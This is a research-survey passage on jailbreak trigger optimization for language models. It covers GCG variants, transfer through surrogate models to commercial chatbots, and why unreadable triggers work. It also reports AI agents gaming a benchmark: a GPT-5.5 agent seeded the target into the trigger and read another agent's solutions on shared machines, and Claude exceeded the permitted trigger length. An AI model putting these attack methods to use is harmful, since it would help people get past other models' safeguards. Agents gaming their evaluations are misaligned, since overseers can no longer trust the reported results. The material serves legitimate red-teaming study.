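GCG puts its trigger at the end of the request. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested other positions by inserting five tokens at each possible point in 50 requests and optimizing them for 100 steps on Llama 2. The end never gave the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. A 15-token request has 16 insertion points, so if position made no difference, the end would give the lowest loss in only about three of 50 such requests.

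This method spreads the 20 trigger tokens through the request. The program first puts a placeholder at every point in the request and runs the model once. It then measures how much attention each placeholder receives from the chat markers just before the reply. Attention is the weight the model gives to one token when processing another. Points that receive more attention get more of the trigger tokens, and GCG then optimizes the tokens as usual.

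This raised GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% on Llama 2 7B and from 56% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. The rates on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 stayed at 86% and 68%. The average number of steps to success on Llama 2 7B fell from 138 to about 41. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) examines a simpler variation that keeps the trigger in one block but can place it before the request instead of after.

### Many short searches

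A single GCG run keeps only one trigger at each step, so an unlucky early swap may lead to a poor result. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divided the usual 500 steps among several runs. Their method, BOSS, starts with ten runs of 30 steps, selects four of the resulting triggers, and continues each for another 50 steps.

BOSS also changes how the program chooses a trigger that has to work on many requests. The average loss can be misleading because the loss on an easy request can keep falling long after the attack works on it. Suppose a request succeeds when its loss is below 1, and two triggers are tested on four requests. The first has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.3, and the second has 0.9 on all four. Both average 0.9, but only the second works on every request. BOSS therefore considers the number of requests with a loss below a threshold and the average loss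 on the hardest requests, as well as the overall average.

Xiao and colleagues learned triggers on 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200 others. On Llama 2, the success rate was 43.7% for one long GCG run and 78.7% for BOSS. It was 65.2% when they used the new selection rule only for the final choice, and 55% when they used it only to decide which runs to continue.

In the same experiment, I-GCG without BOSS reached 29.8%, well below ordinary GCG. Jia and colleagues had reported 100% for I-GCG and 54% for GCG on the same model, but they used AdvBench and learned a separate trigger for each request. I-GCG's advantage over GCG may therefore depend on the setting.

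### Claudini: optimizers designed by AI agents

*Claudini* used AI agents to design the optimizers. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Claude Code, wrote search algorithms but never the triggers themselves. It received the code and results of 33 earlier methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed compute budget. It then repeatedly read the results so far, wrote a new optimizer, ran it on a set of targets and used the score to plan the next attempt.

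In the main experiment, an optimizer had to find a 15-token trigger that made a model produce ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can only succeed by optimizing well. Tricks such as suppressing refusals don't help with these targets, and the researchers removed them from the earlier methods. The agent made 100 attempts, first on Qwen 2.5 7B, then on Llama 2 7B and then on Gemma 7B. The researchers tested the resulting optimizers on new random strings and two other models.

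For comparison, they used Optuna, a program that tunes an algorithm's settings, to tune 25 earlier methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 100 trials for each method. The table shows mean losses on new strings across the five models. I-GCG here means only the part of Jia and colleagues' method that makes several swaps at once.

| Optimizer | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
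| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| Best tuned earlier method | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| Claude's best optimizer | 1.85 | – |

Tuning alone brought GCG to the same loss as the untuned TAO-Attack, a method published three years later. When a carefully tuned new method is compared with GCG at its original settings, the new method may therefore look like a better algorithm only because it was tuned. The researchers ask anyone proposing a new attack to tune the methods they compare it against.

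Claude's advantage was largest on Qwen 2.5 7B, where its best optimizer reached a test loss of 0.26. A tuned version of the strongest earlier method reached 2.45, and another tuned method reached 2.24. On Llama 2, the same Claude optimizer did worse than untuned GCG, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15.

The researchers then used the optimizers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The trigger had to make the model output one harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 new instructions, Claude's optimizer succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. None of the agents had worked on this model or this task, so the improvement was not specific to the random strings. The result does not show how the optimizer would do against refusals, because forcing one harmless word is a different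 task from getting a detailed harmful answer.

### What the agents contributed

Most of the progress came from combining earlier methods and adjusting their settings. Claude's best optimizer merged two variants of ADC, the continuous relaxation that shrinks the number of tokens per position, and rescaled gradients inside the network as another method does. Of the versions based on that combination, 46 differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to handle a stuck search, such as returning to the best point so far and changing some of its tokens at random.

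The agents relied heavily on the supplied methods. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of methods. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect their setup contributed, because an agent had to complete a whole attack run before it could learn anything from an idea, whereas a person would stop to examine intermediate results. An agent based on Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same basic idea as Claude and did about as well, with a test loss of 0.24 on Qwen.

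Some agents also improved their scores without improving the search. In a separate run against a safeguard classifier, Claude eventually exceeded the permitted trigger length, tried many random seeds and started new searches from earlier triggers. These changes lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets.

An agent based on GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-string task within eight attempts. The trigger had 15 tokens and the target had ten, so the agent put the target into the starting trigger, which made the target easy for the model to repeat. This gave a test loss of 0.04, lower than any genuine optimizer in the comparison. The shortcut broke no rule, but the researchers excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent to stop using it. The version with the shortcut did worse than the best tuned earlier method on Meta-SecAlign-70B. In another run, the GPT-5.5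 agent found that Claude was running on the same computers, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

Like GCG, the agents' optimizers need white-box access to the model they learn the trigger on. The researchers cite this as one reason to expect little serious misuse.

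## Surrogate models and transfer to other models

A trigger transfers if it also works on a model that was not used to find it. Zou and colleagues note that the triggers Wallace and colleagues learned on the smallest GPT-2 in 2019 also worked on a version about three times as large. In 2023, Jones and colleagues optimized a set of three-token prompts to get toxic text from GPT-2. About half of them also worked on davinci-002, a much larger OpenAI model.

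Transfer supports the argument that closed aligned models are exposed to trigger attacks, even though outsiders cannot calculate their gradients. The reasoning is that attackers can learn triggers on open models, and that these triggers also work on closed models because both share whatever the triggers act on.

There is good evidence that attackers can learn triggers on open models. GCG works on Vicuna almost every time, and an attacker can pick whichever available model is easiest to attack. It is much less certain that other models share the same weakness, and triggers learned on an easily attacked model may work only on other models that are also easy to attack.

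### Three uses of a surrogate

An attacker who cannot compute the victim model's gradients can use those of a surrogate model. The simplest way is to learn a trigger on the surrogate and send it to the victim unchanged. If the attacker can query the victim many times, they can use the surrogate only to shortlist candidates, then keep the one that works best on the victim. They can also train a model on successful triggers from earlier searches to generate new ones.

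A toy example shows what the extra queries are worth. Suppose a search has produced four candidate triggers with these losses:

| Candidate | Loss on surrogate | Loss on victim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.9 |

An attacker who relies on the surrogate alone sends A, the surrogate's top-ranked candidate, which works worst of the four on the victim. An attacker who tests the surrogate's top three on the victim finds that C works best among them. D works even better, but the attacker never tries it because it ranks too low on the surrogate. The attacker needs fewer queries when the two models are more alike.

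### Unchanged triggers on commercial chatbots

In 2023, Zou and colleagues sent unchanged triggers to five commercial models. They ran GCG twice on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and once on those two plus two sizes of Guanaco, another fine-tuned open model. Each run used 25 requests, and they tested the resulting triggers on 388 others.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
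| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trigger from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Trigger from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three triggers joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of several triggers | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The third row shows the better of the two Vicuna triggers. The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three separate triggers, or the long one made by joining them, worked. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests without any attack, so a single trigger added at most 26.5 percentage points. Claude 2 complied with about eight of the 388 requests. The PaLM 2 figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the team sampled eight replies to each input and looked for a harmful one.

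The paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, but "up to 84%" for both in another. The table is the safer source because it shows what each figure measures.

Joining the triggers greatly raised success on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, so the choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of victim.

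### The distillation hypothesis and overfitting

The triggers worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna was an unusually good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, a process called distillation. In image research, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. If the same is true of language models, Claude 2's low attack success rate may mean only that the attackers lacked a good surrogate for it.

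The team proposed testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and learning triggers on the copies. In the one related result they report, triggers learned on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on a group of black-box models than triggers from the other surrogates. But because that average covers several models, it can't show whether imitating Claude makes attacks on Claude in particular more successful.

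Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply during the first half of the search, and success on the black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss kept falling slowly while success on the black-box models declined. The search appears to have overfit to details of the surrogates that the black-box models did not share. An attacker who keeps the trigger with the lowest loss may therefore choose one that transfers poorly.

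### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested transfer on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the journal version of their 2024 study. Six of the models had safety training with RLHF or DPO: two sizes each of Llama 2 and Gemma, and two versions of Starling. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT and OpenChat.

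They used the same combinations of surrogates as Zou and colleagues and learned three triggers on each. Searches could run for up to 24 hours and averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the earlier work. They tested the triggers on the 25 requests used to learn them, which should favor the attack. They reported ΔASR, the increase in success rate from adding a trigger.

On all six preference-optimized models, the average ΔASR was close to zero for every combination of surrogates. Results on the other models were mixed. Triggers from two of the three combinations had some success on MPT, and those learned only on Vicuna transferred to Koala and the smaller Guanaco. OpenChat resisted the triggers even though it had no such safety training. Two attacks that don't use gradients, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred poorly to the six preference-optimized models.

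Vicuna might be a bad surrogate for these six models, so the researchers also learned triggers directly on the six. These triggers often failed even on the models they were learned on. On Llama 2 13B, three triggers raised success by an average of only 4 points. Two of three triggers learned jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 got no harmful answers from either. Triggers also did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions, even though they come from the same developer and share a vocabulary.

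The long searches may be a weakness of this study, given the overfitting seen in 2023. But Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment with its original settings: 500 steps, 388 new requests, success judged by refusal phrases, and the best of three triggers. They got similar rates on both Vicunas, the smaller Guanaco and MPT. They found no transfer to Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 paper gave no transfer rate. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched in the meantime.

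The two studies largely agree on the models both tested. They reached different conclusions mainly because the later one included more models with extensive safety training. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find triggers that transfer to such models, not that none exist.

### Fine-tuned models and an exception

Some models that learned to refuse only from supervised fine-tuning were far easier to attack than preference-optimized models. One was a Llama 2 base model trained on the chat version's answers, and another was trained on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples. Without triggers, these models were almost as safe as the preference-optimized ones on several sets of harmful requests. After 100 steps of GCG, the fine-tuned models had a ΔASR of at least 40 points, while Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling were still at zero. The successful triggers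 also worked on subjects missing from the 25 training requests, such as hate speech.

The best-controlled comparison does not show that preference optimization makes a model robust. Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data twice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, and GCG broke both versions about equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for DPO to work well. In the other comparisons, the models also differ in data and developer, and some went through months of human testing. These comparisons show that certain preference-optimized models resist GCG, but not which part of their training is responsible.

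The model trained on Llama 2's answers is also relevant to the distillation hypothesis. It learned to refuse as Llama 2 does but did not gain Llama 2's resistance to triggers. The team tried to transfer triggers from this model and others, but almost none worked on Llama 2 7B. This suggests that distillation may help triggers transfer but was not sufficient in this case.

### Transfer from one model and one request

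Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, report much stronger transfer. They used ordinary GCG to learn a separate trigger for each of 50 requests on a single model, then tried every trigger on all 50. On Llama 2, a trigger worked on its own request 34% of the time, but the best single trigger worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

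This is surprising, since a trigger should work best on the request it was made for. The team offers three partial explanations. GCG's results vary a lot from run to run, so choosing the best of 50 triggers takes advantage of lucky runs. Some requests yield better triggers than others. The usual target reply may also be a poor objective, so optimizing for a different request sometimes works better. Fewer than 10% of the triggers were this general.

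The best triggers also transferred to some models. One learned on Mistral worked on 100% of the requests on Vicuna, and one worked on 92% on GPT-3.5. But no ordinary GCG trigger learned on another model worked on more than 4% of requests on Llama 2, 2% on Llama 3 or 6% on GPT-4o. These results agree with those of Meade and colleagues.

To improve on them, the team developed IRIS, a method that changes the loss. It penalizes activity along the refusal direction, a pattern inside the model linked to refusing. It also replaces the standard target reply with one the model generates when the researchers suppress this pattern. The table shows success rates on 50 new requests for attacks learned on Llama 3 alone.

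| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The often-quoted 76% on GPT-4o comes from the version built on AutoDAN, which rewrites a handwritten jailbreak and reached 56% without the new loss. The relevant figure for a learned token trigger is 22%, still a large improvement on 2%.

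Differences in loss and selection may help explain the near-zero results of Meade and colleagues. The loss clearly matters, since the change from 2% to 22% used the same optimizer. Selection matters too, because Meade and colleagues averaged over three triggers, while Huang and colleagues report their best of 50. If one trigger in ten is general, a set of three contains one only 27% of the time, and averaging would dilute its effect.

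The choice of metric probably matters less. Both teams used a version of Llama Guard as the judge. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 2% of requests with the ordinary triggers, so subtracting a no-attack baseline would presumably change little. The target models also differ, but both teams tested Llama 2, where even the IRIS triggers had a success rate of only 8%, compared with 82% to 90% on Vicuna and two versions of Mistral. The studies suggest that ordinary GCG triggers rarely transfer to the most resistant models, and that triggers optimized with a better loss can transfer to some of them but not all.

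IRIS triggers from Llama 3 also succeeded on 74% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The team tested reasoning models only with the AutoDAN version, which succeeded on 54% of requests to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. On o1-mini, what looked like an input filter rejected 1,023 of 2,500 attempts before they reached the model. The model refused another 939, and 538 succeeded. An attacker who transfers a trigger to a commercial service may therefore have to get past other safeguards as well as the model.

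### Surrogates with different vocabularies

GCG can add up gradients from several surrogates only if they share a vocabulary, which limits how varied the surrogates can be. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) removes this restriction by not using gradients. Its method, RAILS, replaces tokens at random, converts each candidate trigger to text, and tokenizes the text separately for each surrogate. It then adds up the surrogates' losses, giving more weight to models on which the attack does not work yet.

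RAILS keeps a history of the candidates it generates. When the search ends, it picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search, and uses a judge model to check which ones succeed on the surrogates. It then tries up to 20 of the successful candidates on the victim model, and the attack counts as a success if any of them produces a harmful answer. The table shows some of the results.

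| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The paper's main comparison uses the best set of surrogates for each victim, which an attacker would not know in advance. This gives rates of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, against 53.5%, 19.5% and 12.5% for GCG. Nurlanov and colleagues also say that more varied surrogates consistently improve transfer, but their own figures include exceptions. Three surrogates did worse on GPT-4 Turbo than Llama 2 alone, and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 by more than 20 points. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which implies a test set of 41 requests, so the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo amounts to four requests.

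The results still show that triggers from Llama 2, a preference-optimized model, can work on closed models. Meade and colleagues had found no consistent transfer from preference-optimized models to other open models. Allowing 20 attempts per request may explain part of the difference.

Triggers of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the surrogate, Llama 2, while triggers of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to the victim models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A longer trigger lets the optimizer fit more of the surrogate's peculiarities.

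RAILS appeared in January 2026, but its target models date from 2023 and 2024. The newest target models in the IRIS experiments, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model, are from early 2025. These success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for models released in 2026.

### Asking the victim to rank the candidates

An attacker who can query the victim during the search doesn't need the surrogate to be right about the best trigger. It only has to put some good candidates on the shortlist. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, adapted GCG in this way, with Vicuna 7B as the surrogate. Each step has four parts:

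1. Calculate the gradient on the surrogate and use it to generate candidate triggers, as in GCG.
2. Keep the candidates with the lowest loss on the surrogate.
3. Measure the loss of these candidates on the victim.
4. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss on the victim.

The attacker can also fine-tune the surrogate on the victim's answers during the search, so that the surrogate responds more like the victim to prompts relevant to the attack.

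Two of the researchers read the replies and counted only those that would help with the harmful request. On 50 AdvBench requests, PAL succeeded 84% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 and 74% on a later one. Fine-tuning the surrogate added two or three successes on each version, but on Llama 2 7B the success rate was 48% without fine-tuning and 42% with it.

A random search on Llama 2 with the same query limit but no surrogate reached 26%, so the surrogate nearly doubled the success rate. Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2 when triggers were reused unchanged, whereas PAL used Vicuna to attack the same victim and succeeded on almost half the requests. The experiments differ in other ways, such as PAL learning a new trigger for each request, but the victim's feedback is the obvious explanation. PAL needs access to some of the victim's token probabilities,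 which not every provider reveals.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, developed a similar attack with a harder goal: making the victim produce an exact harmful string. The attack generates random swaps, filters them by their loss on the surrogate, and tests those that pass on the victim. When triggers learned on Vicuna 13B were sent unchanged to Vicuna 7B, none produced its target string. With queries to the 7B model, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time. Using the 7B model as its own surrogate raised the success rate to 79.1%, so a mismatched surrogate still made the attack much less successful.

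The surrogate can be a base model with no refusal training. Hayase and colleagues used one, Mistral 7B, to attack a text-completion version of GPT-3.5. Such a model would be useless for finding triggers that transfer unchanged, because it has no refusals for them to overcome, but it can still help judge which texts make a target string more likely. The attack got GPT-3.5 to produce 86% of the target strings within a small budget, although 28% needed no search because the starting prompt repeated the target string and GPT-3.5 continued the repetition.

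Triggers seemed to transfer better between models of similar size. Within the Vicuna family, the 13B model was a good surrogate for the 33B model but a poor one for the 7B, and the 7B model was a poor surrogate for both larger models. Zou and colleagues had found that triggers learned on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicunas when many different answers could satisfy the request. Transfer is evidently much harder when the target model has to reproduce exact words.

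### Generators and reused triggers

Each of these attacks starts a new search for every request or every universal trigger. Reusing the results of past searches can save some of that work. In 2019, a distilled version of HotFlip used a neural network trained to imitate HotFlip's edits. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) applied the same idea to triggers for aligned models.

GCG normally returns only the trigger with the lowest loss and discards the other candidates. Keeping every candidate and trying them all on the model raised success on Llama 2 from 20% to 77% over 30 requests. The successful requests had an average of more than 12,000 working triggers each.

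Many of these successful triggers had a higher loss than ones that failed. Suppose a target reply has ten tokens. One trigger leaves a loss of 3 on the first token and almost none on the rest, for a total of about 3. Another leaves a loss of 0.4 on every token, for a total of 4. The first trigger has the lower total, but it gives the first token a probability of only 5%, so the model will probably begin with a refusal. The second gives every target token a probability of 67%, so greedy decoding produces the whole reply. Liao and Sun found this high loss on the first token in low-loss triggers that failed.

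*AmpleGCG* collected triggers that worked for 318 requests and trained a Llama 2 base model to write a trigger when given a request. According to the follow-up paper, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), it used 200 triggers per request to keep the training data balanced. The generator writes 200 triggers for a new request in about four seconds. For 99 of 100 new requests, at least one trigger worked on Llama 2, but on average only about 11 of the 200 triggers did.

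Liao and Sun also report 99% on GPT-3.5, after adding an affirmative opening to the generated triggers. As with the other rates that count any success among many attempts, this says more about persistence than about a typical trigger. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least one of $N$ works is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 87% of the time. The attack would succeed much less often against a provider that blocks users after a few suspicious inputs.

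A generator may not need past attacks. The method in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) gives a pretrained diffusion language model the desired answer and samples prompts that might lead to it. The attacker then sends these prompts to the victim model, hoping some will work there too.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, reused triggers as starting points for further search. Their method, DeGCG, first searches on one model for a trigger, aiming only to make the first token of an affirmative reply likely. It then continues the search on a second model with the full reply as the target. The second step requires that model's gradients, so DeGCG cannot attack a closed model.

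On Llama 2, an ordinary GCG search with the same total number of steps succeeded on 19.5% of test requests. Starting from another model's trigger raised this to 25.2% to 29.6%. Running both stages of the search on Llama 2 gave 39.0%, so a good part of the improvement came from splitting the search in two rather than from using another model's trigger. On Mistral, where ordinary GCG already reached 84.4%, starting from another model's trigger gave 78.6% to 86.8%.

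Liu and colleagues also report success rates for triggers learned on several models and sent unchanged to other models. The rate on Starling is 74.5%, whereas Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to that model. The 74.5% includes any requests that Starling would have answered without a trigger. Meade and colleagues also gave Starling standing instructions to avoid harmful content, which may have made it harder to attack.

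### Why triggers transfer

Attacks may transfer partly because language models have so much in common. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that many have similar architectures, learn from text derived from the same web crawl, and start from the same few base models. Open models also often learn from published conversations with commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues mention a related theory from image research, which holds that networks learn patterns that predict the right answer but that small changes can disrupt. Networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an attack on those patterns would work on all of them.

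If these accounts are right, similar models should share triggers, so the failures between the two sizes of Llama 2 are hard to explain. Huang and colleagues propose more specifically that general triggers switch off a refusal mechanism that many aligned models share, while ordinary triggers merely force particular words. The gain from their new loss supports this. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the ordinary loss and 50% with the penalty on the refusal direction and the usual target reply. Using the model's own uncensored replies as targets added only 8 points. The penalty also improved transfer, though its small effect on Llama 2 suggests that the mechanism is not identical in every model.

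Nurlanov and colleagues looked for an explanation in how models tokenize the triggers. On average, 49% of one model's vocabulary also appears in another's, but when two models tokenize a RAILS trigger learned on several surrogates, 84% of the tokens match. They take this as a sign that the search finds patterns common to all the models. The comparison is weak because a large vocabulary contains many rare tokens that a trigger would seldom use. For triggers learned on a single model, 81.1% of the tokens matched, only about three points lower.

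Triggers may also fail to transfer because they are optimized for needlessly exact wording. A standard target reply is a fixed string, so a trigger has to use some of its tokens to make the surrogate say "here is a tutorial" instead of "here's a tutorial". If the victim model tends to word its reply differently, those tokens are wasted or harmful to the attack. In PAL's attack on the later version of GPT-3.5, only 6 of the 37 successful replies repeated the target text. The other 31 answered the request in different words, and some of them started with a title or went straight into the content.

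The same reasoning would explain why triggers transfer much better for general requests than for exact strings, and why long triggers and long searches can hurt transfer. With an exact target string, a long trigger or a long search, the optimizer would keep fitting details that matter only for the surrogate.

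## What unreadable triggers mean and how they act inside a model

Researchers often call learned triggers uninterpretable, which can mean at least four things. A person may be unable to read the trigger as language, predict its effect from the text alone, say which of its tokens matter, or explain how it changes the model's calculations. A trigger can be uninterpretable in one sense but not another. An ordinary English word may have an effect that few people would guess, while anyone with access to the model can find which tokens of an unreadable string matter by deleting them one at a time.

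### Readable triggers and biases in the data

Wallace and colleagues searched for a word that would make models label SNLI's sentence pairs as contradictions, and the most effective was "nobody". The word is readable, and because it is a negation, a person might guess the direction of its effect. But few would expect it to work on almost every pair, because "nobody a man is outside" is ungrammatical and doesn't deny that a man is outside.

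This happens because the people who wrote SNLI's second sentences often contradicted the first by writing that nobody was there or that everyone was asleep. Models trained on these pairs learned to associate such words with the contradiction label, whatever the first sentence said. "Never" was another strong trigger for pairs in which the first sentence implied the second, and "sleeps", "nothing" and "none" were among the best for pairs with neither relation. The bias also explains why "nobody" worked on a third model, which the team had not used in the search but which had learned from the same data. Its accuracy on implications fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

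Adding "nobody" to the input is an experiment, so it certainly shows that the word causes the wrong answers. The evidence that dataset bias is the reason is correlational, because it consists of the best triggers matching words already known to go with a label. Retraining a model on data without the bias would test this explanation directly.

The triggers for reading comprehension were partly readable too. The search placed "why", "how" and "because" around the target answer for "why" questions, and words such as "time" and "since" for "when" questions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the words next to an answer and on the type of question. Their sentiment triggers made less sense, perhaps because they had banned words that express sentiment. The trigger that made negative reviews look positive contained "comedy" twice. The trigger that made positive reviews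 look negative combined two ordinary words with an actor's surname, none of them obviously connected to bad films.

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, but some contain recognizable instructions. The team that introduced GCG in 2023 found one suffix that included a request to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in it. This is close to what the loss rewards, since the target reply started with "Sure" and repeated the request. The search started from an arbitrary string and reached this wording only by lowering the loss. Part of another suffix mentioned grammar and the proper use of a colon, which has no clear relation to the goal. The team had the impression that triggers learned on several requests and models had more recognizable structure, but did not measure this. A readable fragment only suggests how a trigger works, and confirming the explanation would require rewording the fragment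 and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

### Why the search ends in odd strings

GCG's loss depends only on the probability of the target reply. A swap that lowers the loss from 1.20 to 1.19 ranks above one that leaves it at 1.20, even if the first replaces a verb with a closing bracket. The candidate tokens come from the whole vocabulary, which includes fragments of code and of many languages. The trigger also has a fixed length, so the search must fill every position, even if a shorter trigger would work.

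Readable strings are also extremely rare. Suppose fluent text leaves about 20 plausible choices for each next token, a perplexity of 20. Then about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible twenty-token strings are fluent. If fluency made no difference to the loss, the search would end on a fluent string about once in $10^{64}$ attempts.

Errors in the gradient estimate do not explain why the triggers look odd, because *RLPrompt* (2022) searched for useful prompts with reinforcement learning and also found strange ones. Adding a fluency constraint produced prompts with much lower perplexity. One, meant to make a model rewrite sentences more positively, was "I love my life" followed by an opening bracket.

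### Garbled prompts that work like ordinary ones

An unreadable string might still carry a meaning for the model. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts that have the same effect as a given natural one. They sampled 100 outputs from Vicuna for an ordinary, harmless prompt $a$, and used GCG to find another prompt $b$ that made these outputs as probable as possible. They measured the difference between the prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

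$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(\cdot \mid a)} \big[ \log p(d \mid a) - \log p(d \mid b) \big]$$

which is zero if both prompts give every output $d$ the same probability. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the 100 outputs and asked it to guess the prompt.

One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The optimized prompt was a string of word fragments with only a few recognizable pieces, such as "stars", but its divergence was 4.4. A typical output was therefore about 80 times less probable under the optimized prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's guess than under the original.

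Across 100 prompts, a GCG search from an arbitrary start matched the original prompt's effect more closely than GPT-4's guess 54% of the time. A search that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time. These results show that a prompt can closely reproduce the effect of an ordinary sentence without being readable. They don't show that models prefer gibberish, because GCG was directly minimizing the quantity used for the comparison.

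The team also tried to make the prompts easier to read. Adding a penalty for improbable wording worsened the match on 70% of the prompts. Removing about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text, from a vocabulary of 32,000, made no significant difference. So the foreign and special characters were unnecessary, and the search had used them only because they were available.

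Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to make chat models reproduce exact sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench's harmful strings. The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki" and "ipedia", although these never appeared in the sentences. The models were probably trained on a lot of Wikipedia text, so a token typical of its pages may make an encyclopedic sentence more likely. Prompts for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target text, and the number of shared tokens was not significantly related to whether the prompt worked.

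The attack worked best on harmful targets. On Llama 2 7B, it reproduced 55% of the harmful strings, 40% of the Wikipedia sentences and 20% of the emails. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that alignment does not extend to such unusual inputs. But the harmful strings were also among the most predictable targets. Success depended strongly on target length too, and it fell below 3% for targets made of random tokens. A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless sentences of equal length and perplexity.

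### Scrambled text and its keywords

The most direct test of whether models understand such strings is in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They took a short text, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A GCG-style search then changed tokens to make two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as likely as possible to restore the original. They gave the resulting text to other models and asked ordinary questions about it. Some texts described invented entities, so a model could not answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models not used in the search.

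| Text given to the model | Invented entities | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, before the search | 54% | 27% |
| Scrambled, after the search | 80% | 54% |

Much of the information survived shuffling, but the search added a good deal that models not used in the search could also use. Base models with no chat training could also solve some of the scrambled arithmetic problems. Given eight worked examples in ordinary language, the base versions of Mistral and Llama 3 solved 38% and 42% of them, so this ability does not depend on alignment or instruction training.

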